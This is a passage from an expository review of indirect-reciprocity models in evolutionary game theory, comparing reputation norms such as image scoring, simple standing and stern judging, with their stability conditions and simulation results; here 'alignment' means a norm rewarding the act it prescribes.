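The derivation also yields 16 more lenient norms, which Murase and Hilbe call the "secondary sixteen". Under these, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and becomes good anyway. This makes a bad reputation less harmful, because a player with one misses one benefit but also avoids helping once. V falls from b to b − c, and since V must exceed c, the norms are stable only if b is more than 2c. They still meet this condition when b = 3 and c = 1. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the leading eight look more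 natural because costly apologies are common across human cultures.

To check the result, they tested all the deterministic norms numerically with error rates of one in a thousand and rejected any with a cooperation rate below 98%. The leading eight and the secondary sixteen were the only norms to survive in the standard model, where only the donor's reputation changes.

### How much alignment does the donation game need?

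Of these 24 norms, 18 satisfy the reward condition in every case and are therefore aligned. The other six (L7, L8 and four of the secondary sixteen) fail it only when a bad donor meets a bad recipient.

Even in this situation, a stable norm can be misaligned only if a bad donor stays bad whatever she does. Stability requires the norm to prescribe whichever act pays better. If refusing would make her good, she should refuse and save the money. If only helping would make her good, she should help, because the reputation is worth more than the cost. In both cases, the prescribed act earns her a good reputation. If neither act would, she should refuse, since helping would gain her nothing.

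Such meetings are too rare to matter much, so L7 and L8 are almost as cooperative as the aligned members of the leading eight. Wei and colleagues observe something similar in groups of three or more. Successful norms there can prescribe almost any behaviour towards several bad partners at once, because successful societies seldom reach that situation and selection has little influence on how people act in it.

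L7's misalignment even makes it slightly more stable. A bad donor who meets another bad person stays bad, so bad reputations last slightly longer and good ones are worth more. In the running example, V rises from 3 to 3.15, and the smallest ratio of b to c that keeps the norm stable falls from 1.11 to 1.06. In the calculations of Glynatsi and colleagues, which include all three kinds of error, L7 is stable over a wider range of conditions than any other member of the leading eight. L8 has the same V as L7 if observers never mistake a refusal for help. Under L1 and L2, V is only 2.90, mainly because bad donors help everyone, so a bad reputation does slightly less harm to the person who has it.

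Sasaki and colleagues arrived at the same pattern of reputations as L7 from a different starting point: they doubted that people would want to track both parties' reputations or decide whether a refusal was justified. Under their Staying norm, observers use image scoring when the recipient is good. When the recipient is bad, they suspend judgement and the donor keeps her existing reputation. A good discriminator can therefore refuse a bad recipient and stay good without anyone having to approve of the refusal. Under L7, observers still watch the encounter and then reassign the old reputation, so Staying needs less observation.

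Suspending judgement helps when defectors are common. Sasaki and colleagues modelled populations of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and discriminators, in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread. Under the four familiar rules, discriminators must make up at least c/b of the population, or one third in the running example, to take over from defectors. Under Staying, the share they need shrinks towards zero as assessment errors become rare.

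The difference comes from the reputations that each norm gives discriminators and defectors. Under simple standing and stern judging, a defector who refuses to help another bad defector becomes good, and discriminators then help him. Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators become bad by refusing to help defectors, and other discriminators then stop helping them. Staying avoids both problems because a donor's reputation doesn't change when the recipient is bad, so good discriminators stay good and bad defectors stay bad.

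If everyone in a population of discriminators becomes bad at once, good reputations recover more slowly under a norm that doesn't reward people for refusing to help the bad. Suppose each person then acts as a donor once per round, and observers misjudge 5% of actions. Under stern judging, everyone refuses to help, as the norm prescribes, and 95% are good after one round. Under Staying or L7, only the 5% whom observers misjudge become good in the first round, and the others can recover only by meeting them. The share of good people takes seven rounds to pass 90%.

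Norms can sustain cooperation without alignment more easily if recipients' reputations can change too. Murase and Hilbe searched the 1,048,576 deterministic norms of this kind, or 524,800 after removing copies with the labels swapped, and found 2,944 that were stable and fully cooperative. Under 128 of these, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad, as under image scoring, but the recipient becomes good. Refusal can therefore pass a bad reputation to the donor without increasing the number of bad players, and a bad player who acts as a donor before being a recipient again loses the bad reputation.

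These norms need b to exceed 2c because a bad reputation now ends after a player's next encounter, whether as donor or recipient. The player has only an even chance of missing a benefit, so V is b/2. The same trade-off appears if a leading-eight norm forgives recipients once somebody has refused them. In Murase and Hilbe's simplest measure of sensitivity to errors, refusals per error fall from 4 to as few as 2.5, but the norm again needs b to exceed 2c.

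### Norms with costly punishment

A donor may have a third option, which is to pay α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. Glynatsi and colleagues derive all the deterministic norms that remain stable and fully cooperative when such costly punishment is available and errors are very rare. Good people still help each other under all of them. The norms form six classes, according to what a good donor does to a bad recipient and what a bad donor does to a good one:

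| Good donor, bad recipient | Bad donor, good recipient | Value of a good reputation | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | help | b | b > c |
| punish | help | b + β | b + β > c and b + β > α |
| refuse | refuse | b − c | b > 2c |
| punish | refuse | b − c + β | b + β > 2c and b + β > c + α |
| refuse | punish | b − c + α | b > 2c − α |
| punish | punish | b − c + α + β | b + β > 2c − α and b + β > c |

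The top row is the leading eight and the third is the secondary sixteen. As before, all six conditions require a good reputation to be worth more than the most costly act the norm prescribes, which costs either c or α. A good reputation is worth more if bad people are punished as well as denied help. With b = 3 and β = 3, it is worth 6 in the second row instead of 3, so people will follow the norm even if punishing somebody costs them more than helping would.

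In every row, the prescribed act earns a good reputation, while any other act may earn a good or bad one, depending on the act and the situation. So the reward condition still holds when a new act is added, with the same exception as before. Glynatsi and colleagues leave the verdicts open when a bad donor meets a bad recipient, and let self-interest determine what the donor does.

The last two rows are peculiar because a bad donor who meets a good recipient regains a good reputation by giving up α to harm the recipient. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest reading this as an apology, since the donor's own loss is what supports cooperation. In the fifth row, a larger α makes cooperation easier to sustain, even though the recipient has done nothing wrong and loses β.

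## Why does image scoring fail, and can it be rescued?

Image scoring looked successful at first. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated 100 players whose scores ran from −5 to +5, a finer scale than the good and bad of most later models. Each player started at 0, gained a point for each act of help and lost a point for each refusal. A player's strategy was a threshold, k, and she helped any recipient whose score was at least k. Players with k = −5 helped everyone, and those with k = +6 helped no one.

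A player who helped lost a tenth of what the recipient gained. Each generation had 125 random pairings, so the average player had two or three encounters. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The first generation had a random mix of thresholds, but by generation 150 almost everyone had k = 0, and by generation 166 no other strategy survived. A threshold of k = 0 is the strictest at which two newcomers still help each other. Once everyone has it, everyone helps and nobody's score falls below zero.

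This success didn't last when Nowak and Sigmund added mutation, giving one child in a thousand a random threshold. Cooperation then rose and fell in endless cycles. First, discriminators drove out defectors. Unconditional cooperators then did as well as discriminators, because there was hardly anyone left to refuse, and their numbers could grow by chance. Once they were common, defectors exploited them and took over, until discriminators returned. When the simulation left out unconditional cooperators, cooperation lasted much longer.

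Cooperation also depended on how many people saw each encounter. In another version, only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers updated their opinion of the donor. Over ten million generations, strategies with k at or below zero averaged 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### Why look at the recipient's score?

Nowak and Sigmund noticed that discriminators lower their own scores when they refuse to help low-scoring recipients. In 2001 Leimar and Hammerstein built on this to object that a self-interested donor has no reason to look at the recipient's score, since helping raises the donor's score equally whoever the recipient is. She should look only at her own score, helping when it is too low and refusing everybody once it is high enough.

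In some of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, when all donors looked only at their own scores, they helped in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. When donors also considered the recipient's score, they helped in 55% to 80%. So cooperation under image scoring depends on people consulting the recipient's score, although nobody gains by consulting it.

Discriminators had probably won partly by chance. In a single population of 100, a strategy can spread by luck if it does only slightly worse than its rivals, and the differences were small because helping reduced a player's payoff by little. Leimar and Hammerstein simulated a population divided into groups and found that this structure affected whether image scorers prospered. They also added players who used standing, and these players could invade the image scorers.

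### How one mistake spreads

In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) found that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity when people make errors, but the standing strategy remains evolutionarily stable.

To see why, suppose everyone is a discriminator with a good reputation, and each person is a donor once and a recipient once in every round. In the first round Ana means to help Ben but fails, and nobody makes another mistake.

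| Round | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana fails to help Ben and becomes bad | Ana fails to help Ben and becomes bad |
| 2 | Cleo refuses Ana and becomes bad; Ana helps Dev and becomes good | Cleo refuses Ana and stays good; Ana helps Dev and becomes good |
| 3 | Emil refuses Cleo and becomes bad; Cleo helps someone and becomes good | everyone helps |
| 4 | Farah refuses Emil and becomes bad; Emil helps someone and becomes good | everyone helps |

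Under simple standing, Ben and Ana each lose one benefit because of Ana's mistake, and the losses stop there. Under image scoring, somebody loses a benefit in every later round. Cleo, Emil and Farah all do what a discriminator should do, and each is refused help for it. The chain of refusals ends only if it reaches an unconditional cooperator. If Emil had helped Cleo despite her bad reputation, he would have stayed good, and Cleo would have regained her good reputation by helping the next person she met.

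If people act in random order, the chain is less regular. Ana may get a chance to help someone before anyone refuses her, or two people may refuse her first. But each bad person still makes one other person bad on average.

Each new mistake starts a new chain. If 5% of attempts to help fail and observers never misjudge anyone, the share of good discriminators under image scoring shrinks by 5% in each round. Fewer than half are good after 14 rounds and fewer than a tenth after 45. *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Berger and Grüne, 2014) shows that cooperation among such discriminators falls to zero at any failure rate above zero. The share levelled off at 34% in the earlier example only because observers there also made mistakes, some of which gave bad people good reputations. Under simple standing, when 5% of attempts to help fail, about 95% of people are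 good in the long run.

### Why mixing in unconditional cooperators doesn't help

Since unconditional cooperators break the chains, a mixed population might do better than one of only discriminators. In Nowak and Sigmund's simplified model, which has two scores and no errors, such a mixture can resist defectors if it contains enough discriminators. Panchanathan and Boyd showed that errors remove this protection too.

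Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, give a short proof for a population that players enter one at a time. They compare the payoffs of the three types and find that

discriminators' lead over defectors = h × unconditional cooperators' lead over defectors

where h is the share of encounters in which discriminators try to help. The reason is that every refusal is the same bargain under image scoring, and discriminators just take it less often than defectors do.

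With b = 3, c = 1, 5% of attempts to help failing, and everyone's score known, helping earns more than refusing if more than 35% of the population are discriminators. Above that level, unconditional cooperators do best because they help most, so they spread and the share of discriminators falls. When it reaches 35%, helping and refusing have equal payoffs. Defectors then do as well as everyone else, and a small random drop in the share of discriminators lets them take over.

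The biologist Michael Fishman had found that the mixture does resist defectors if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. Brandt and Sigmund found that this resistance disappears when players enter at different times. Their result doesn't depend on how many rounds people play. It also holds if the types make errors at different rates, if discriminators distrust people they know nothing about, or if discriminators help everyone while their own score is bad.

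Standing avoids the problem because it doesn't count justified refusals against a player, so discriminators can do well while defectors do badly. According to *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Panchanathan and Boyd found that ordinary and contrite discriminators could each be stable under standing.

### Is standing too demanding?

Standing requires more knowledge than image scoring. To judge Cleo's refusal, an observer has to know that Ana was bad, which depends on whom Ana refused and whether that person was good, and so on. Brandt and Sigmund doubted that people could always keep track of this. People could rely on rumour instead, but that leaves more room for misunderstanding and manipulation. Berger and Grüne add that somebody has to build and pass on these reputations, and that cooperation can break down if doing so lowers their payoff even slightly. Image scoring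 needs only a record of what people did, and in laboratory experiments people tend to help those who have helped others.

These are good reasons to look for a version of image scoring that works. Each proposal below changes the model, and the important detail is usually which mutants it allows.

### Acquaintances who accumulate with age

Brandt and Sigmund themselves propose that people get to know more of the population as they grow older. If average knowledge is high enough, discriminators and unconditional cooperators can settle into a mixture that defectors can't invade.

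It works because discriminators can refuse to help only the bad people they recognise. As a discriminator ages, she recognises more of them and refuses more often each round. She keeps what she would have given in the current round, while donors in that round judge her by her last act, when she refused less often. Discriminating therefore lowers her payoff slightly less than it would if her knowledge stayed constant, and discriminators settle at a higher share of the population than is needed to keep defectors out.

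Suppose everyone plays ten rounds, and the share of people they know about rises steadily from 10% in the first round to 100% in the last. With b = 3, c = 1 and 5% of attempts to help failing, the stable mixture is 78% discriminators according to Brandt and Sigmund's formulas. A player gains by helping as long as discriminators make up more than 71%, so the mixture has some protection against chance fluctuations.

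The protection depends on people having a lifespan of this kind. If every round is equally likely to be a player's last, the same formulas give no margin, however quickly knowledge grows, and defectors again tie with everyone else. Discriminators benefit in the ten-round example because they refuse more often late in life, when they have fewer rounds left in which to suffer for it. Brandt and Sigmund remark that people in their model should become less generous with age.

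But a player who knows she is in her last round has no reason to help anyone. Someone who helped everybody for nine rounds and nobody in the tenth would earn more than either type in the mixture. Brandt and Sigmund's model contains only discriminators, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, so this strategy cannot appear as a mutant.

### Forgiving a single refusal

Looking at more than one past act might also help. A result from Nowak and Sigmund hints at this. In an error-free population where everyone has k = 0 and scores can be any whole number, up to about 74% of players can start with scores below zero and the population still becomes fully cooperative.

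Berger (2011), in *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity*, proposed "tolerant scoring", under which a donor learns of two of the recipient's past acts and refuses only if both were refusals. The rule is still first-order, because it ignores whom the recipient refused. In a 2010 talk of the same title, Berger showed that a population can learn to adopt this strategy and mostly cooperate, for suitable costs, benefits and error rates. Cleo's refusal of Ana now does little harm, because Emil will usually also see an act of help.

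Berger compared tolerant discriminators only with unconditional cooperators and defectors. Berger and Grüne later allowed every strategy based on a threshold. If donors see two acts, this adds a strict discriminator, who refuses anyone with even one refusal in the sample. The new mutant matters a great deal. The table uses their formulas for a population of tolerant discriminators, with b = 3, c = 1 and 5% of attempts failing:

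| Player | How often they help | How often they receive help | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant discriminator (resident) | 94.7% | 94.7% | 1.895 |
| Lone unconditional cooperator | 95.0% | 94.8% | 1.893 |
| Lone strict discriminator | 85.3% | 92.9% | 1.935 |
| Lone unconditional defector | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The residents resist invasion by both of Berger's rivals, though only barely by the cooperator. Strict discriminators do invade. They help about nine percentage points less often than the residents, but the help they receive falls by less than two points, because the residents forgive most of their refusals. Yet a population of only strict discriminators can't sustain cooperation.

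Tolerance can be stable in other conditions. Helping slightly more often costs c each time and brings in extra help worth b multiplied by how sharply donors respond to a better record. Residents can resist invasion when this cost and benefit roughly balance at their own rate of helping. Players who help more then receive too little extra help to cover the added cost, and players who help less lose more than they save.

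Berger and Grüne prove that such a balance exists whenever donors see at least two acts and the discriminators can sustain cooperation among themselves. For each of these thresholds, there is a range of b/c in which the strategy resists every other threshold strategy. When donors see two acts and 5% of attempts to help fail, b/c must be between about 5.3 and 10.3. Unconditional cooperators invade above that range, and strict discriminators invade below it.

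With b = 3 and c = 1, tolerant discriminators are stable only if between 9% and 18% of attempts to help fail. Fewer errors make them less stable, because two refusals then rarely occur together and a player who occasionally refuses on purpose loses almost nothing.

Observing more acts allows more thresholds. Berger and Grüne find that with five observed acts, some threshold is stable over a sizable part of the possible combinations of error rate and c/b, though the ranges can be extremely narrow when errors are rare. The most tolerant discriminator can be stable even if nearly 80% of attempts to help fail, as might happen in a society too poor to help, but then at most about a fifth of encounters end in help.

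Leimar and Hammerstein's objection also applies to Berger and Grüne's model, where the help a person receives depends only on how often she has helped. A mutant who ignored everyone's record and refused the same share of people at random would earn exactly as much as the residents. If she chose that share well, she could usually earn more. The proof doesn't cover her because she isn't a threshold strategist. Tolerance can give people a reason to help at about the right rate, but not a reason to refuse the bad in particular.

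### Changing the game

That reason can come from the payoffs. In the donation game, helping costs c whatever the other person does. In other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose, the advantage of defecting over cooperating may be larger when your partner defects than when your partner cooperates. Economists call this strategic complementarity.

Suppose you gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector, and each defection on your record lowers your future payoff by 1.5. You then do better by cooperating with people you expect to cooperate, since defecting would gain 1 and lose 1.5. You do better by defecting against people you expect to defect, since that gains 2 and loses 1.5. The record can treat all defections alike, and nobody has to judge whether a past defection was justified, because the gain from defecting already depends on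 what the other person does.

With enough complementarity, people can sustain cooperation using simple records of this kind and a tolerant trigger strategy, in which they stop cooperating with a partner whose record contains too many defections. An unconditional cooperator can't invade, because she gives up 2 to protect a reputation worth 1.5. The donation game has no complementarity, because a player gains c by defecting whether or not the partner cooperates.

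### Agents that care about the future

The most recent defence replaces evolution with learning. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which each agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that have brought it the most reward. A discount factor, γ, measures how much an agent values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Agents know their partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume it is good.

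Geng and colleagues find that discrimination is stable under image scoring exactly when γq > c/b, which is the familiar condition q > c/b adjusted for impatience. They also simulated 100 agents with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, so γq was about 0.9, far above the required 0.2. The agents started as defectors and learned to help partners with good reputations.

However, the model required agents to defect against bad partners, so they learned only how to treat good ones. The result therefore shows that discriminators can resist unconditional defectors, but not whether they would resist unconditional cooperators, because no agent could become one.

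Whenever the condition holds, an agent free to choose would do better by also helping bad partners, since image scoring rewards this as much as helping good partners. More patience makes this more attractive. Geng and colleagues let agents choose freely in every situation under the leading eight, and find all eight norms stable if γ is greater than c/b and reputations are almost always known.

### What a misaligned norm needs from outside

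Under image scoring, a good reputation can reward people for helping, but not for refusing to help people with bad reputations. They therefore need a reason from outside the norm to keep refusing. Strategic complementarity provides one, because it means that people give up more payoff by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator.

Without second-order assessment, something else has to keep people from trying more profitable behaviour. In the models, the modeller does this by excluding strategies such as no longer helping in the last round, refusing at random, or helping players with bad reputations. In a real community, it would take a strong habit or an authority that punishes people for helping outcasts. But such an authority would be judging people by whom they help, which is second-order assessment.

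## Which norms win in evolutionary simulations?

A stability test begins with a population that already follows a norm and adds a rare mutant. It doesn't show how the population came to follow that norm. Evolutionary simulations usually start with people who behave at random and let them copy one another for thousands of generations. To do well in these simulations, a norm has to spread while it is still rare, produce cooperation once it is common, and then persist.

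In many of these simulations, Ana compares her payoff with that of a randomly chosen person, Ben, and copies his strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (Ben's payoff − Ana's payoff)))

where β measures how much payoffs influence her. If β is 1, she copies him 73% of the time when he earns 1 more than she does, 50% when they earn the same, and 27% when he earns 1 less. Because people sometimes copy a less successful strategy, a strategy can take over a small population by luck. A mutant that earns exactly as much as the residents takes over a population of 50 with probability 1/50, a process that biologists call neutral drift. A mutant that earns very slightly less has almost the same chance, although it fails in a stability test.

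If mutations are rare, everyone follows the same strategy most of the time, and the population occasionally switches to another. Researchers calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy and how often people help each other under it. Average cooperation can be low even when a cooperative norm is stable, because the population may spend most of its time defecting.

### Stern judging under public assessment

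In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe used one of the 256 third-order assessment rules, and its members could follow any of the 16 action rules. In every generation, each person met everyone else in the tribe once, and successful action rules spread within the tribe. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict. The loser's assessment rule then moved towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few of the winner's members replaced people in the losing tribe.

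Pacheco and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b, with 10,000 generations per run. Stern judging emerged under every type of conflict they tried, from a simple comparison of average payoffs to a war of attrition. Discriminating is the best reply under stern judging, so the winning norm rewards what it prescribes.

Pacheco and colleagues counted the eight verdicts of the assessment rule separately. A verdict became part of the final norm if it had a frequency of at least 98% in more than half of the runs. Those runs could differ from one verdict to another, so stern judging did not necessarily win every run.

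The count may also favour stern judging because it is the only assessment rule among the leading eight that stays the same when "good" and "bad" are swapped throughout. Swapping the labels in simple standing gives a rule that looks different but produces the same behaviour. If half the runs ended with simple standing and half with its relabelled copy, there would be no majority on the verdicts where the two versions differ.

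Pacheco and colleagues attribute the success of stern judging to its clarity. Every encounter offers one good act and one bad act, and anyone can regain a good reputation in a single move. But image scoring also has both properties, and it did considerably worse than the other norms when they tested several separately. Unlike stern judging, image scoring lets people stay good by helping everybody, which makes reputations worthless.

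Stern judging can succeed without competition between tribes. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) models a single population of 5 to 130 people who always use the same second-order assessment rule. Each person can be an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, a discriminator or a reverse-discriminator, who helps the bad and refuses the good. With b = 5 and c = 1, stern judging produced the most cooperation at every population size. Simple standing came second, and was nearly as good in the larger populations. Shunning did worse, and image scoring was generally last except in very small populations.

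The formulas in that paper also give the level of cooperation once everyone is a discriminator. In a large population where 8% of attempts to help fail and the other errors each occur 1% of the time, the share of encounters that end in help is:

| | Helping the bad is bad | Helping the bad is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing the bad is good** | stern judging: 82% | simple standing: 83% |
| **Refusing the bad is bad** | shunning: 9% | image scoring: 16% |

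The rules in the top row meet the reward condition, and those in the left column meet the penalty condition. Among discriminators, meeting the reward condition raises cooperation by about 70 percentage points, while meeting the penalty condition slightly reduces it.

So alignment explains why stern judging and simple standing produce more cooperation than the other two rules, but not why stern judging does better than simple standing. That difference comes from how much time the population spends playing strategies other than discrimination. Under simple standing, everything unconditional cooperators do counts as good, so they earn almost as much as discriminators. They can take over by drift, and defectors can then exploit them. Simple standing does better when attempts to help fail more often, because the failures create recipients with bad reputations, and unconditional cooperators waste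 help on them.

Under stern judging, unconditional cooperators also lose their good reputation when they help recipients with a bad reputation. The penalty condition therefore matters more in a simulation than in a stability test, where a small disadvantage is enough to stop a mutant. Shunning also meets this condition. It can produce more cooperation than simple standing when the population is large, selection is strong, and few attempts to help fail.

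Stern judging has a second advantage: its symmetry lets two of the four action rules sustain cooperation. The population spends roughly half its time with everyone discriminating and half with everyone reverse-discriminating. In the second case nearly everyone has a "bad" reputation, but people help those who are bad, so cooperation is just as high. Under simple standing, only discriminating can sustain cooperation.

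### More complex norms

An observer might also care how long a bad person has been bad. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, let judgements depend on the recipient's previous reputation as well as the current one. This gives 65,536 assessment rules and 256 action rules. They simulated each assessment rule in a population of 50, again with b = 5 and c = 1.

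Only about 0.2% of the rules, or roughly 130, produced cooperation above 90%, and stern judging was one of them. Simple standing did well when people could choose among 16 action rules, but not when they could choose among 256. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021), earlier work on second-order norms generally ranked simple standing just behind stern judging and found that shunning and image scoring could not support cooperation above 50%.

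The 2018 paper measures a rule's complexity by counting the conditions in its shortest logical formula. Image scoring has a complexity of 1, because a donor is good if she helped. Simple standing has a complexity of 2, because a donor is good if she helped or the recipient was bad. Shunning also has a complexity of 2, and stern judging has a complexity of 4. No rule more complex than stern judging produced more cooperation, and stern judging's lead over the most complex rules grew when using complicated action rules reduced people's payoffs.

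The successful rules shared a pattern when the recipient's reputation had stayed the same for two judgements in a row. Donors became good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing to. Good donors stayed good by refusing to help a bad recipient and became bad by helping one. For discriminators, these verdicts satisfy both the reward condition and the penalty condition, except when a bad donor meets a bad recipient.

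Four of the leading eight fit this pattern: L2, L5, L6 (stern judging) and L8. L2 and L6 are consistent, L5 is aligned, and L8 is misaligned only when two bad people meet. Under the other four, including simple standing, good donors can help bad recipients without losing their reputation. Santos and colleagues found that the four that fit were also the most cooperative of the leading eight.

### Groups that compete for members

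In the simulations described above, an assessment rule either applied to everyone or changed after a conflict between tribes. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) instead let individuals move between two groups. Each group has its own assessment rule, and its members agree on the reputation of each person in both groups. Everyone is a discriminator, and people tend to join the group with higher payoffs.

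The larger group has an advantage because its members agree with more of the people they meet. A rule is therefore strong if a group that uses it can start as the minority and still take over. Stern judging was strong in this sense against each of the other three familiar rules, with one exception against shunning. The table shows how many people each group considers good, and therefore tries to help, when the groups are equal in size and each error occurs 2% of the time:

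| Rival rule | Stern judgers' opinion of their own group | Rivals' opinion of their own group | Stern judgers' opinion of rivals | Rivals' opinion of stern judgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96% | 96% | 75% | 83% |
| Image scoring | 96% | 73% | 65% | 78% |
| Shunning | 97% | 10% | 36% | 7% |

Stern judging's advantage over simple standing comes entirely from encounters between groups, in which stern judgers receive help 83% of the time and give it 75% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, their average payoff from these encounters is 1.74, compared with 1.42 for followers of simple standing. Both rules are aligned with the discriminator, so alignment can't explain the difference. Stern judging wins because its followers are less generous to people who judge differently.

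The same advantage can help a misaligned norm. Shunners rarely help one another, but they help only 7% of stern judgers while receiving help from 36% of them. When b is 2, this imbalance roughly offsets what shunners lose by cooperating so little within their own group. Kessinger and colleagues find that shunning can be the stronger rule in this case. But as the shunning group grows, the population becomes vulnerable to unconditional defectors. When b is 10, stern judging or simple standing can displace shunning even if 80% of people start as shunners.

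Kessinger and colleagues also tested stern judging against the rest of the leading eight. It was stronger than all of them except L8, which had the advantage when b was low. The two norms differ only in that L8 gives a bad reputation to a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient.

### Getting started among defectors

That verdict matters when most people are defectors, because two bad people then meet very often. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) studied how norms spread in this situation. Its simulations have 50 players, who hold private opinions and watch every encounter. In the first set of simulations, each norm competed only with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

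Simple standing is evolutionarily stable but did badly, partly because a single follower had almost no chance of taking over a population of defectors. Under simple standing, defectors with bad reputations gain good ones by refusing to help one another, and the follower then helps them. Under L1, these refusals count as bad, so defectors keep their bad reputations and receive almost nothing from L1's followers. The population spent a large share of its time at each of L1, L2 and L7, and cooperation was high under all three.

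L1 and L2 are aligned, but L7 is not, because it prescribes these refusals and then condemns them. All three norms have the same effect on defectors, who refuse to help regardless of what the norm prescribes. L4 differs from L7 only in approving of these refusals. It is aligned but poor at invading defectors, so L7's misalignment helps it invade them, and does little harm once cooperation is common.

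Simulations on networks support the same conclusion. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, each population starts with one of the leading eight, and unconditional defectors keep arriving. As conditions become harsher, L3 to L6 typically fail first, then L1 and L2, while L7 and L8 last longest.

Misaligned norms may even be necessary for cooperation to begin. In *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues (2017) simulated 500 discriminators, each with their own opinions and one of the 16 second-order assessment rules. A discriminator whose rule makes everyone bad always defects, and one whose rule makes everyone good always cooperates. They then excluded one rule at a time, ran each version 50 times, and called a rule indispensable if average cooperation without it was below 10% after 1,000 generations.

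Without errors, shunning and image scoring were indispensable, though both are misaligned with the discriminator. With two kinds of error at a rate of one in a thousand, simple standing was also indispensable. Stern judging was not indispensable in either condition, but removing it in the error-free condition limited cooperation to about 30%, even when b was large.

Shunning and image scoring help cooperation evolve because they condemn every refusal to help. While defection is common, their followers see most people as bad and so don't lose payoff by helping them. In the error-free runs, shunning first drove out the rule that makes everyone bad. Stern judging then replaced shunning, and cooperation rose sharply. Simple standing and other lenient rules came later, because strict judgement was no longer needed to keep defectors out. In runs with errors, the population usually reached cooperation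 without stern judging first becoming the most common rule.

Image scoring was never as common as shunning in the early stages, but shunning couldn't overcome the defectors without it. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that image scoring suits both the early and later stages. It condemns all refusals, so its followers spend less on help when they are among defectors. It also approves of all help, so they keep cooperating with other lenient people later.

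The way people inherit rules in this model may make shunning look more necessary than it is. Each person inherits the four verdicts separately from two successful parents, with occasional mutations. Shunning is an intermediate step between the rule that makes everyone bad and stern judging, because it differs from each by one verdict. Excluding shunning removes that intermediate step. It also adds mutations to the population, because anyone who would have inherited shunning receives a random rule instead.

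### Losing cooperation through drift

People may stop judging by a cooperative norm even after it has taken over. In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, Xu, García and Handfield (2019) let individuals choose one of 4 action rules and one of 16 assessment rules, which gives 64 combinations. Reputations are public, but after each encounter the partner uses a personal assessment rule to decide what reputation to report.

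Cooperation almost disappeared. In the smallest populations it reached 7% of the level that the best single rule produced when everyone had to use it, and in populations of more than 50 it reached about 3%. Unconditional defectors made up over 80% of the population in the long run, even though discriminators who judged by any of the four familiar rules could resist a direct invasion by defectors.

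Cooperation can break down when a mutant acts like everyone else but judges differently. Ana, for example, might still help people with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, but report that everybody is good. Her reports have almost no effect on her own payoff, so her way of judging can spread by drift. Once enough people judge as she does, defectors keep good reputations and take over. Xu and colleagues compare this to pollution, because an inaccurate report harms everyone who relies on reputations without lowering the payoff of the person who makes it.

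Cooperation recovered when they restricted the assessment rules that people could choose. With 50 people and b/c = 5, some of the results were:

| Assessment rules allowed | Encounters that end in help | Share of the best single rule's level |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging and simple standing | 71% | 85% |
| Stern judging, simple standing and shunning | 38% | 46% |
| Stern judging and image scoring | 30% | 36% |
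| Stern judging and shunning | 29% | 34% |
| Simple standing and shunning | 27% | 33% |

Xu and colleagues explain the success of the first pair by the similarity of its rules. They call similar rules "aligned", which is unrelated to whether a norm rewards what it prescribes. Similarity can't be the whole explanation. Stern judging differs by one verdict from both simple standing and shunning, yet it produced more than twice as much cooperation when paired with simple standing as when paired with shunning. Simple standing and image scoring also differ by only one verdict, and together they produced less than 20% cooperation.

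Alignment explains these results better. Discriminators who refuse to help bad recipients have good reputations under both stern judging and simple standing, so they continue to help each other if the population drifts from one rule to the other. If it drifts towards shunning or image scoring, the same refusals give them bad reputations.

Murase and Hilbe found a different way that drift destroys cooperation. They ran about 550 million simulations on a supercomputer so that all 2,080 distinct combinations of an action rule and a third-order assessment rule could compete. In a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, cooperation stayed below 20%. Cooperation was close to zero when they allowed only the 36 combinations that use second-order information.

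Norms such as L1, L2 and L7 could replace defectors in these simulations, but unconditional cooperators then replaced these norms, either directly or after another cooperative norm had taken over. Unconditional cooperators earn about as much as followers of these norms and never mistakenly refuse someone who deserves help. Once unconditional cooperators were common, defectors returned.

The result changed when the population was divided into groups of 50. People played only within their own group and usually copied its members, but occasionally copied an outsider. With all 2,080 norms available and many groups, almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of benefits and error rates. A few groups continued to defect, which kept unconditional cooperators from taking over the other groups. When only second-order norms were available, cooperation usually remained below 50%.

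The most successful norms were L1 and a variant of it under which bad donors should refuse bad recipients. L1 is aligned but not consistent. The variant is misaligned because a bad donor stays bad after refusing a bad recipient as prescribed. L3 (aligned) and L7 (not aligned) sometimes became more common later.

### How much of this is due to alignment?

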